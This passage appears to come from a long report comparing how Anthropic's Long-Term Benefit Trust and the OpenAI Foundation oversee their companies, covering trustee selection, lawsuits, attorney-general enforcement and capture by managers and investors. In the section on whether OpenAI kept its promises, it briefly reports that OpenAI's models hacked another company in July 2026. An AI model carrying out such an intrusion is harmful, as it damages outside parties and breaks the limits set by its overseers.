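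Anthropic said Fontaine's appointment addressed the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk, and Dario Amodei connected it to his belief that democracies should lead in responsible AI development. Shah gave a similar reason for Cuéllar's appointment, saying the Trust needed people who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. Cuéllar had also helped lead a California working group on the most advanced AI models, which made him the closest to a replacement for Christiano, though his work was in policy.

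Daniela Amodei expected Bernanke to help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers, and Anthropic said he would contribute to its economic research. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, also saw the appointment of someone so prominent as a deliberate signal. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs's record of following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field," and Shah pointed to Stubbs's experience of leading large scientific projects.

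Many of these are better reasons for hiring an adviser than for choosing an overseer. Bernanke could advise Anthropic on jobs without having any power over its board. Independence of mind is more relevant to oversight, and Anthropic did mention it. Daniela Amodei's remark about Stubbs is one example, and when Shah welcomed Bernanke, he named independence among the standards the Trust looks for.

Trustees who are not safety researchers may still take the danger seriously. Bernanke recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. The trustees also have a broad right to ask the company for information and resources, presumably including expert help. But someone has to know which questions to ask, and the trustees have not clearly added that expertise through the directors they choose. None of the three directors in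 the Trust's seats in October 2026 was a safety researcher, though Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, has experience with having to prove that a product is safe before selling it.

### How OpenAI's directors choose directors

Formally, only the OpenAI Foundation's directors can elect new directors or, by majority vote, remove a colleague from the board. Four of the six removed Sam Altman this way in November 2023. But the deal that brought him back as chief executive a few days later also settled who would oversee him, so the outgoing directors did not choose their successors freely.

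Three of the four who had voted against Altman gave up their seats: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

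After that, the board went back to choosing its own members. In March 2024 it added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Altman regained his seat at the same time. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June 2024, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. The investor Adebayo Ogunlesi joined in January 2025.

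Simo later left the board to run OpenAI's applications business, much as Cuéllar left the Trust to work for Anthropic. Summers resigned in November 2025 after a congressional committee published his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Outsiders had no vote on whether he stayed, but bad publicity can evidently force a director out. It is more likely to do so over a personal scandal than over poor oversight, because outsiders rarely see poor oversight.

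Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and has now served as a trustee for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's trustees include two researchers who know AI safety well, Christiano and Kolter, while Anthropic's include none.

### Should trustees choose their own successors?

The best argument for letting trustees choose their own successors is that it keeps everyone else from packing the body. Neither investors who want faster growth nor a president who wants a favor from the company can install a friendlier trustee. Anthropic's founders can recommend a candidate but can't impose one. This protection will matter more once the founders have left and the trustees are the main guardians of the mission.

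Letting trustees choose their successors also helps to keep the purpose constant. People who joined because they believed in a mission will probably look for successors who believe in it too, whereas an elected body might change its aims whenever an election changed its members. Trustees are also well placed to judge one another, since they see who prepares for meetings and who asks awkward questions.

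But people tend to choose others like themselves. If the first members shared a blind spot, their successors may well share it, and no one else can vote to correct it. Anthropic's trustees work in different fields, and four of the original five have left, so the Trust is not limited to its founding members. But all four current trustees have made their careers largely in American institutions, while their mission is to benefit humanity. One-year terms allow turnover without requiring it. A limit on the number of terms would require it, though the Trust would then lose experienced members. OpenAI's board is larger and has also changed a great deal since 2023, though it took a crisis to start those changes.

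Deference to the company is harder to detect. A trustee who knows that the chief executive dislikes a candidate may drop the name before anyone votes, and the public would never hear of it. The company's lack of a veto protects only trustees who are willing to argue. Still, Anthropic's chief executive can only give the trustees his opinion, while OpenAI has less protection. Altman rejoined its board in March 2024, before it chose Nakasone, Kolter and Ogunlesi, so he was entitled to vote on people who would help oversee him.

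The most serious objection is that nobody may be able to correct the trustees' mistakes. If three of Anthropic's five trustees are wrong about what the mission requires, the other two can't outvote them and may lose their seats for trying. In 2023, Anthropic offered the stockholders' failsafe as an answer to this problem, reasoning that few people get a design like this right on the first try. Under that design, the majority needed to use the failsafe rises as the company's technology grows more powerful. This helps protect good decisions from being overturned by investors, but it also makes bad ones harder to correct when the stakes are highest.

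OpenAI's trustees don't answer to stockholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can act if the Foundation neglects its charitable purpose, and in one respect they are a better check than stockholders, because neither official stands to profit from OpenAI's growth. But they mainly enforce the law, and a board can make poor appointments without breaking it.

Failures to act are even easier to overlook. Anthropic's trustees left one of their own seats empty for almost three years and were slow to replace Kreps on the company's board. loops urged them to fill his seat, which was about all an outsider could do.

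## Who can make trustees explain themselves or take them to court?

Anyone can write to the trustees, but the trustees don't have to reply. A lawsuit is harder to ignore, but only a few people can bring one. State attorneys general can sue the directors of a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic and some of its stockholders can sue the Trust's members. Stockholders can also sue the directors of either company for neglecting its public purpose. Members of the public who own no shares usually can't bring any of these lawsuits.

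### Why charities answer to attorneys general

A charity has no owners to complain if its directors misuse its money, and the people it exists to help may be too scattered to organize, so American law has the state attorney general act for them. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the state's attorney general represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, "all of humanity." California also has authority because its charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out.

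Courts usually turn away members of the public who try to enforce a charity's purpose. Without that rule, anyone who disliked a museum's new wing could take its directors to court, and the museum would spend donations meant for paintings on lawyers. Exceptions include fellow directors, who can generally sue, and donors, whose suits some courts will hear.

An attorney general can't win a case just by disagreeing with a charity's directors. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, argued in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general could step in if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee let a dangerous model be released for commercial reasons. Commercial motives are hard to prove. A committee that studied the evidence and wrongly concluded that a model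 was safe has probably broken no law.

### Who can sue Anthropic's trustees?

In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries monitor the trustees. A niece, for example, can sue her uncle if he spends the money he holds for her on himself. Anthropic's Trust is a "purpose trust," which exists to achieve an aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue. Delaware law lets the document that creates such a trust name someone else to enforce it.

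Anthropic and some groups of its stockholders can enforce the Trust, its designers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023. A group must have held a large enough percentage of the company for long enough, but the designers did not give the percentage or the period.

Neither is well placed to complain that the trustees are too easy on the company. Anthropic would have to sue the trustees for failing to restrain it. Its board would presumably decide whether to sue, and the trustees choose most of the board.

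Stockholders have more reason to sue trustees who cost them money, and they could base a claim on the Trust's purpose, which covers profit as well as the mission. If a trustee used the board seats to stop a lucrative model, stockholders could accuse the trustee of neglecting profit.

Some stockholders may care more about the mission than the share price, and they could sue to defend the mission. Bilanz reported that, shortly before the offering, Anthropic presented a plan to put 5% of its stock into a fund that could give to charities or support the mission in other ways. If people independent of the company ran such a fund, it might become the first large stockholder with a reason to object if the Trust was too timid in defending the mission.

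The designers did not mention any role for an attorney general. They set up the Trust as a purpose trust and did not describe it as a charity, so the usual state supervision of charities probably does not cover it. A Delaware trust institution also serves as "administrative trustee," but its job is to ensure that Delaware's courts and law apply, and it does not police the other trustees.

### What shareholders can enforce

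Under Delaware's statute, only stockholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its purpose. To sue, they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Listing therefore makes a large difference. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. That is a lot of money for a household but little for a pension fund or a rich activist. OpenAI is not yet listed, so the 2% rule applies. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If that stake is still 26% of the company, 2% is worth about $15 billion.

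Winning a suit is much harder than qualifying to bring one. The statute protects directors whose decision was informed and free of personal interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013, but suits over the balance have been so rare that courts have given boards little guidance on what would count as getting the balance wrong.

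A board that nearly always chose profit might therefore be safe. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's parent company Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, and concludes that all three end up favoring money when it conflicts with their mission. If Lévesque is right, stockholders who care about the mission have much to complain about but little chance of winning in court.

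### What OpenAI promised two states

The attorneys general have already changed one company's plans. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control, leaving the nonprofit to fund work in areas such as health and education. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California were investigating, and after they pressed the company, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 they let the restructuring go ahead on conditions.

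Those conditions are in the California memorandum and a Delaware "Statement of No Objection," which are nearly the same. These are the main ones:

| What OpenAI promised | What the attorney general can demand |
|---|---|
| The Foundation keeps control of the company | 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new company mission or weaker rights for its special shares |
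| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | That the company keep this rule in its charter and follow it |
| The Safety and Security Committee can approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security | A copy of the contract that gives it this right, and notice before its authority changes materially |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs | That it do so free of charge, with the Foundation's board settling any disagreement |
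| A second Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, stays off the company's board | An appointment within a year |
| The company reports publicly on its progress toward the mission | A report at least once a year |
| Leaders meet the attorney general's office | Quarterly meetings with senior company staff, and two a year with a committee of the Foundation's board |

The second promise goes well beyond what the law requires of a public benefit corporation. A director who voted to release a dangerous model could not defend the vote by citing what a delay would have cost investors. But OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security." Not For Private Gain faulted the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

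Other promises are weaker than they sound. OpenAI agreed to publish its Charter, a statement of principles. The Charter includes a pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival comes close to building human-level AI first. The attorneys general can insist that the Charter stay on the website, but they would have more trouble enforcing the pledge, because it does not appear in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI also promised that most of the company's directors would be independent, but the board decides which directors qualify.

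### How an attorney general would enforce the promises

Before letting another company take control of OpenAI's business, the Foundation must send Bonta's office a notice containing all the material facts. The 21-day period begins only once the notice is complete. The office can ask for more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. It cannot veto the deal, so if it objects and OpenAI proceeds anyway, it has to persuade a judge to intervene.

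California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI agreed in the memorandum that San Francisco's Superior Court would settle their disputes. In a letter to Bonta that May defending its plans, OpenAI (2025) had acknowledged arguments about how far his authority reached and whether California or Delaware law applied. Bonta can now sue over a broken promise in a court whose authority OpenAI has accepted. Neither side can end the agreement alone. It sets no fines, so the judge would have to choose the remedy.

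Delaware can also go to court. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that both states made their approval conditional on OpenAI meeting the conditions. Soon after the deal, Jennings told the *Financial Times* that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom."

This procedure suits a merger, which takes months, much better than a model release. OpenAI does not have to notify the attorneys general before it releases a model. The Foundation's duty to pay for experts covers only transactions that require notice, so a state that wanted specialists to examine a model would have to find the money elsewhere. Officials might not discuss a worrying release until the next quarterly meeting, after millions of people had been using the model for weeks.

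### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

OpenAI met one deadline in the agreement about six weeks early, in September 2026, when Paul Christiano became the second Foundation director with no seat on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard critics published at the end of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum because the Foundation's other nine directors still sit on both boards.

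The first annual mission report seems to be late. Not For Private Gain found none in September 2026 and expected one soon, because a year would have passed in late October. No news coverage suggests it has appeared since. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI has some room to argue about when the first one was due.

Outsiders can check little of the rest. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and judged that OpenAI was clearly keeping five. It could only presume that OpenAI was keeping another eight, usually because it had seen no sign of a breach. It does not know, for example, whether the required meetings with the attorneys general take place.

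The coalition thought that OpenAI might be breaking three of its promises. It doubted that most of the company's directors were independent, and it found no evidence that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the company. It also questioned whether the company was putting safety first, mainly because OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026. California's attorney general is investigating the hack, so the safety promise may be the first to be seriously tested.

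Critics also disagree about whether OpenAI has kept its mission. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses the company of quietly dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain counts the mission as unchanged since then. Both could be right, because the memorandum protects only the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation at the time of the restructuring.

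### What Elon Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its mission. He argued that Sam Altman and others had betrayed the charity he had helped fund. OpenAI replied that he had no right to sue. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, ruling that Musk could sue as a donor even though some of his money had reached OpenAI through an intermediary.

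In May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The trial therefore never settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the restructuring stood.

The ruling on donors may still help another donor, though it came from a trial court and does not bind other judges. But a donor is an odd person to speak for humanity. Musk, for example, owns a competing AI company and stood to gain if OpenAI lost. Donors also can't do much about Anthropic, because it raised its money by selling shares.

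One trustee did have to explain himself at the trial. Zico Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. The public learned this through a rival's lawsuit rather than voluntary disclosure by the Foundation.

### What the trustees publish

| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
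|---|---|---|
| Rules | The trust agreement has been public since October 26, 2026 | The agreements with the two states are public, but key documents on the Safety and Security Committee's powers are not |
| Votes | Not published | Not published |
| Reasons | Statements about new trustees, and a commentary in the company's annual report | Little beyond Kolter's testimony |
| Report on the mission | Published in 2026 and due every year | Due every year, but none found by September 2026 |

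Until the filing in October, Anthropic's Trust was the more secretive of the two. As loops noted, the Trust did not have to make public filings of its own.

OpenAI has now fallen behind on publishing its rules. The Foundation's board set out the committee's authority in an unpublished resolution of September 2024. The public also can't see the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or the one that entitles the Foundation to staff and technology. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the first contract, so the state may know much more about the committee's powers than the public does.

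Anthropic is also ahead on reporting. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years, but not to the public. Anthropic (2026) published a *Public Benefit Report* anyway and promised one every year. In the report, the company assesses its progress under five headings, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits. The Trust's commentary takes up about two pages at the end.

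Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work." The principle is good, but the company is still assessing its own work, and readers can't question the trustees about their two pages. OpenAI's private meetings with the attorneys general come closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, because those officials can ask follow-up questions and sue if the answers don't satisfy them.

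One reason to publish the rules is that people can't tell how strong the Trust is without knowing how large a majority of stockholders can override it. The companies also want the public to believe that they have limited their own power, and a promise with secret exit clauses isn't very convincing. Publishing the rules would do little harm, since they contain no customer data or instructions for misusing a model.

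Reasons for particular decisions are more sensitive. If the Safety and Security Committee explained exactly why it had delayed a model, it might tell attackers what the model could do. Trustees may also speak less frankly if they expect their words to be published, and a trustee's public doubts about a listed company could move its share price. Some of the information trustees discuss will belong to customers. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic could even withhold information from its own trustees if it needed to protect customers' confidential data.

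Delayed publication would solve much of this. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years, and Ben Bernanke worked under those rules when he chaired it. AI trustees could publish their votes each year and, once the danger has passed, explain why a model's release was delayed. They could also immediately disclose how many times they had objected to something, which would be of little use to a hacker.

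### Does an elected attorney general speak for the public?

Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, which gives OpenAI's trustees a link to the public that Anthropic's trustees don't have. If Jennings or Bonta let OpenAI ignore its promises, voters could in theory replace them. But Delaware's attorney general represents all of humanity in this matter and is elected by a state of only about a million people.

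Even Californians are unlikely to choose an attorney general for how he handled a nonprofit's board, because crime and consumer fraud affect them more directly. Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI by June 2026, but over user safety, data practices and the protection of children, which voters can easily understand. An official who prevents a disaster that few people expected will get much less credit.

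State officials also have reasons to go easy on the company. The California memorandum opens by praising OpenAI for creating thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits for the state. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's commitment to stay in California among Bonta's achievements, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. Having just celebrated that commitment, he is in a weaker position to threaten the company. Delaware has a similar problem because it earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there.

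Politics can also lead an attorney general to intervene. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the Hershey Trust from selling its chocolate company. An official who wants attention might attack an unpopular AI company over a reasonable decision.

Expertise and time are also limits. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to review OpenAI's restructuring. Its review took more than a year, and California's took a year and a half. The states had that long because OpenAI wanted their approval before restructuring. Deciding whether a new model is dangerous requires different experts and a much faster answer, and charity regulators tend to have small staffs.

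Officials can also question Anthropic, but not as supervisors of a charity. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies in October 2026 about safety incidents and safeguards. The commission was investigating whether the companies had put consumers at risk, not whether the trustees had done their job.

The attorneys general got so much from OpenAI because a charity wanted to reorganize a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars and needed them not to object. They will have less leverage now that the deal is done, although they can still sue. Anthropic was never a charity and did not need their consent, so no attorney general has had the same chance to ask anything of its trustees.

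## How can managers, founders and investors gain control over trustees?

Trustees can keep all their legal powers but stop using them against the company. This can happen through capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the people it should be checking. Capture seldom involves bribery. Trustees who hear mostly management's account of a risk, or who expect to need the company's goodwill later, may start siding with management without noticing. Founders and investors can also bypass the trustees by winning over the directors the trustees elect, or by making it too expensive for the company to stop its work.

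### Managers control most of what trustees know

Most trustees have other jobs, such as running a charity or a think tank. They depend largely on the people who build and sell the models for information about the dangers.

Managers can mislead trustees without lying. Suppose a new model gives useful help with a dangerous biology question in three tests out of 100, and the previous model did so in one. A manager can report that the new model was safe in 97% of tests, or that the failure rate has tripled. Both statements are true, but a trustee who hears only the first will probably worry less.

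Helen Toner, a director on OpenAI's earlier board, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT, so its managers may not have thought the release worth mentioning. But if managers decide what the board hears, the board can't correct their view of what matters.

OpenAI announced in 2024 that company leaders would brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that its requests for more information had delayed some models, so its members evidently don't accept every briefing as complete.

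Anthropic's trustees can ask for information, but under the 2023 design the company could refuse a request if the effort or expense was clearly unreasonable compared with the benefit to the Trust, according to the designers' account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. This is a sensible limit on pointless requests, but the company presumably decides first what is unreasonable, and trustees may not know enough about the information to challenge a refusal.

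The designers also wanted "a close working relationship between the company and the Trust." Managers will probably be more open with trustees they know and like. But trustees will also find it harder to accuse those managers of recklessness.

Little is publicly known about what staff, lawyers or budget either group of trustees has of its own. Anthropic's trustees can request resources, but those resources come from the company. The trustees would need separate lawyers in a serious dispute, because two of the Trust's three designers were partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that also worked on Anthropic's share sale.

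Critics found no evidence that the OpenAI Foundation has its own staff to oversee the company. The Foundation could easily afford them, since it announced plans to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI when OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025.

Safety testers could report directly to AI trustees, as financial auditors do to corporate audit committees. Since 2002, US law has required the outside auditor of a listed company to report to a committee of independent directors, who can also hire their own advisers at the company's expense. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to accept outside evaluators who work inside it. If these evaluators reported directly to the trustees, managers would no longer control the trustees' main source of information.

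### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, which is a public benefit corporation. They must pursue the charity's mission in their foundation role, but when they act as directors of the business they must also consider stockholders' financial interests.

The two duties often require the same decision, but they can conflict. Suppose the Foundation wants 50 of the company's best engineers to examine a model, and the company needs them to finish its next product. The California memorandum lets the Foundation's board settle the disagreement, but nine of that board's members would also have a duty to the company.

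The overlap would matter even more if the Foundation wanted to replace the company's directors. If a simple majority is enough, it would need six votes. Only two of its directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not on the company's board. At least four votes would therefore have to come from members of the board the Foundation was trying to discipline, and they might have approved the decision that caused the dispute.

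OpenAI's agreements with the two states reduce this conflict on safety and security, where it is most dangerous. The company's directors may consider only the mission on those issues, so a director who serves on both boards should reach the same answer on each. Sam Altman also left the Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, after its first few months. But the three members who then remained alongside Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all later served on the restructured company's board as well.

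Overlap does help with the information problem, because people who attend the company's board meetings know more about the business than outsiders who see it a few times a year. It would make sense to keep a few directors on both boards to inform the others, but to give most of the Foundation's votes to people who serve only the Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the nonprofit scholar Ellen Aprill warns that outsiders struggle to judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to find out whether the nine directors are managing the conflict well.

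The Foundation would have a conflict of interest even if no one sat on both boards. Its stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, so if halting a release cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper. It also has a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Even a director who owns no stock might sincerely believe that the money at stake would save more lives than stopping the model. Anthropic's trustees are less tempted this way, because the Trust's share carries no claim on profits.

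### Customers, suppliers and future employers

Some OpenAI directors also run companies that do business with it. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service agents built partly on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, an app that offers chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals. Adebayo Ogunlesi leads an investment firm with large holdings in data centers, which become more valuable as AI companies need more computing power.

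Critics worry that directors whose outside businesses use the company's models have their own reasons to want new models soon. A business customer wants good prices, early access and a steady supply of better models, and it may not want to anger its supplier. But customers also suffer when an unsafe model embarrasses them, and both Sierra and Poe can use other companies' models. There is no public evidence that any of these directors voted to protect an outside business.

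OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, and Taylor has said he would step aside from decisions where Sierra's interests overlapped with OpenAI's. Stepping aside works well for a contract between the two companies but badly for model releases. Every release affects all of OpenAI's customers, so a chair who stepped aside each time would miss many of the board's most important decisions.

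Anthropic has promised that its trustees own no equity, but the directors they elect can have outside interests. One of those directors, Vas Narasimhan, runs the drug company Novartis, and Rijo notes that the prospectus includes a case study of how a competitor, Lilly, uses Anthropic's technology. Narasimhan might therefore have to vote on matters that affect a rival. Delaware law does not ban such conflicts, and it generally lets a board approve a deal that benefits one of its directors if that director discloses the interest and enough disinterested directors agree.

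Jay Kreps, another director the Trust elected, may have resigned in May 2026 because of a conflict of interest. loops presumes this was the reason but cites no statement from Kreps confirming it. Resigning removes a conflict more completely than missing a few votes, but it left the trustees with only three directors for months. During that time the chief executive could break ties, except, as loops notes, on matters where he had a conflict of interest.

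The company can also influence trustees through the prospect of a job. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fidji Simo both went from overseeing a company to working for it. Neither move proves that anyone did the company a favor. But a trustee who hopes for an offer has a reason to avoid conflict with the company, and the public can't tell whether that hope affected a vote. Barring trustees from working for the company for two years after they leave would remove much of this temptation, but it would also put off some good candidates.

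### What the co-founders' votes control

The co-founders' majority in Anthropic's general vote gives them a great deal of power over the company, but it does not let them choose the Trust's directors.

| Decision | What the co-founders can do with 50.1% of the general vote |
|---|---|
| Electing the three directors outside the Trust's seats | Choose all three |
| Electing or removing the Trust's four directors | Nothing |
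| An ordinary shareholder proposal | Pass it or defeat it |
| A merger or a change to the charter | Block it, or provide the general stockholder vote after the board approves |
| Releasing a model or replacing the chief executive | Nothing directly, because the board and managers decide |

Popular AI points out that the co-founders keep their 50.1% majority however many new Class A shares the company issues. Four of the seven co-founders can decide how to use it. Several hold senior jobs at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. The people who run the company can therefore choose three of the seven directors who oversee them.

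Managers, founders and investors can win a board vote without controlling the Trust. If the directors in the general-vote seats agree, they need only one of the Trust's four directors to join them. The trustees can replace that director afterward, but the decision may already have taken effect. The trustees also need extra approval to fill one of their seats. If that approval comes from the co-founders or from directors the co-founders chose, the trustees can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

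Founder control may also last longer than it first appears. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the seven can name successors in a confidential, ranked list. If those successors count toward the minimum number of founders needed for Class F to continue, people whom the public can't identify could eventually help control the general vote.

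Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has some further influence through charities. Rijo found that two charities had given him permanent authority to vote their Anthropic shares. Those votes could matter most if the co-founders disagree, because their 50.1% then follows the split among Class A votes. The two charities also can't use those votes against him, which weakens the hope that charities will act as independent shareholders and challenge a timid Trust.

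Class E stock gives other employees a vote on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Rijo reports that employees lose this stock if they join a competitor. A safety researcher who quits in protest and joins another AI company therefore loses this vote, while colleagues who approve of management's decisions stay and keep theirs. However deeply employees care about the mission, many also own ordinary shares, and all work for managers whom the Trust might want to restrain. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly supported their chief executive against the board in November 2023.

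The general vote alone does not appear to let the co-founders override the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique of the stockholders' "failsafe", objected that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing to mean that the co-founders can now overrule the trustees, but only if they persuade employees to join them.

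### Money that comes with conditions

Investors and suppliers can pressure trustees without having any votes. An AI company orders computing power long in advance and counts on future sales to pay for it. By the time a trustee objects to a dangerous model, the company may already need that model's revenue to pay its bills.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Zinner puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026.

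Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, though Anthropic redacted the targets in the public version of the contract. If the directors chosen by the trustees held back a popular model and revenue fell short, Anthropic could lose funding from Google as well as income from customers. The directors would already know about the targets, which could influence their decision without anyone at Google contacting a trustee.

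Broadcom is a supplier, lender and shareholder of Anthropic. It rents equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent. According to Rijo, the notes normally carry 9% interest, but 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, the difference would cost Anthropic $400 million a year.

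The pressure is much weaker for a short delay than for a long one. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private sale. That would cover the $70.7 billion due within a year and leave about $46 billion, before counting revenue from existing models. The company can probably afford to hold one model back for a few months. Stopping development for several years would be much harder to afford, and the trustees might one day need to demand it.

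The private sale also loosened some of the conditions. Google and AMD together bought $12.5 billion of stock, which counted toward money they had already offered conditionally, so Anthropic now has that cash whether or not it meets its targets. Zinner finds no evidence that suppliers have used their contracts to pressure the company.

Large investors have little formal power over Anthropic's board. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, as do all seven companies that bought stock in the private sale, so none can use those shares in the general vote. The shares generally become voting stock if a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but all Class A holders together still have only 49.9%. Rijo reports that Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, although Zinner puts its holding after the offering at 14.6%. The two percentages were presumably calculated differently.

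OpenAI's position is similar. Microsoft owned about 27% of the business after the 2025 restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation, but the Foundation appoints all the directors. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, an obligation that limits on voting rights don't affect.

Trustees would have more influence if they examined large contracts before the company signed them. They could ask what would happen to each payment if a model were six months late, and push for terms that allow delays for safety. Once the company has signed, they may have to choose between a risky release and a financial crisis.

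### Do strong founders protect the trustees or replace them?

Anthropic's supporters can reasonably see founder control as a defense of the mission. Selling shares brings in investors who may care only about returns, and without Class F those investors could elect three directors and pass shareholder proposals. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to insulate its leaders from investor pressure. KSL reports that the prospectus calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," and if that is right, the trustees have gained powerful allies in them.

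The changes to the board partly support this view. Before the offering, a class of investors elected one of the seven directors. The co-founders can now choose that director, and the Trust has kept its four seats.

Critics can answer that the trustees are meant to restrain the co-founders too. Mowshowitz expects the co-founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the Trust to take charge only after enough of them leave. Until then, the trustees must oversee managers who choose the other three directors, can block a merger and, with employees' help, can overrule the Trust. Trustees may therefore decide that an objection is not worth making.

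Both views are partly right. The co-founders' votes protect the trustees from outside investors, which is valuable as long as the co-founders remain committed to the mission. But the Trust is most useful if the co-founders change their minds or misjudge a danger, and in that case their votes weaken it. Investors can't fix this, because they have even less reason to slow the company down. The trustees would be safer if overriding them required the consent of a group that neither works for the co-founders nor profits from the company.

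### How to tell capture from agreement

Trustees who never object may be captured, or they may honestly think management is right. A short record isn't enough to tell which. Suppose independent trustees would object to one major decision in ten, and captured trustees to none. Even the independent trustees would have about a 35% chance of going ten decisions without an objection. Over 30 decisions, the chance falls to about 4%, but a company may take years to make that many major decisions.

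Formal objections are also an incomplete measure of capture. Managers may drop a plan because they expect the trustees to oppose it, so trustees who look passive may be doing their job well. Captured trustees could also stage a few objections to things that don't matter. It would help to know how often plans changed after the trustees saw them, and how much those changes cost the company. The delays that Kolter's committee caused by asking for more information are some evidence that OpenAI's trustees are not completely captured, but they do not show how many releases a fully independent committee would have delayed.

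The best test of whether trustees sincerely agree with management would compare their judgments with those of outsiders who see the same evidence. Before a major release, each trustee would write down a judgment without knowing what management recommended. A few independent experts, bound to secrecy, would do the same. If the experts also saw no reason for delay, the trustees' agreement with management would look sincere. If the experts would have delayed six releases out of 20 and the trustees none, the trustees would need to explain the difference.

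Those written judgments would also show when trustees changed their minds. A trustee who wanted to delay a release on Monday but approved it on Friday may have seen a new test result. If all that happened in between was a meeting with the chief executive, capture is the more likely explanation.

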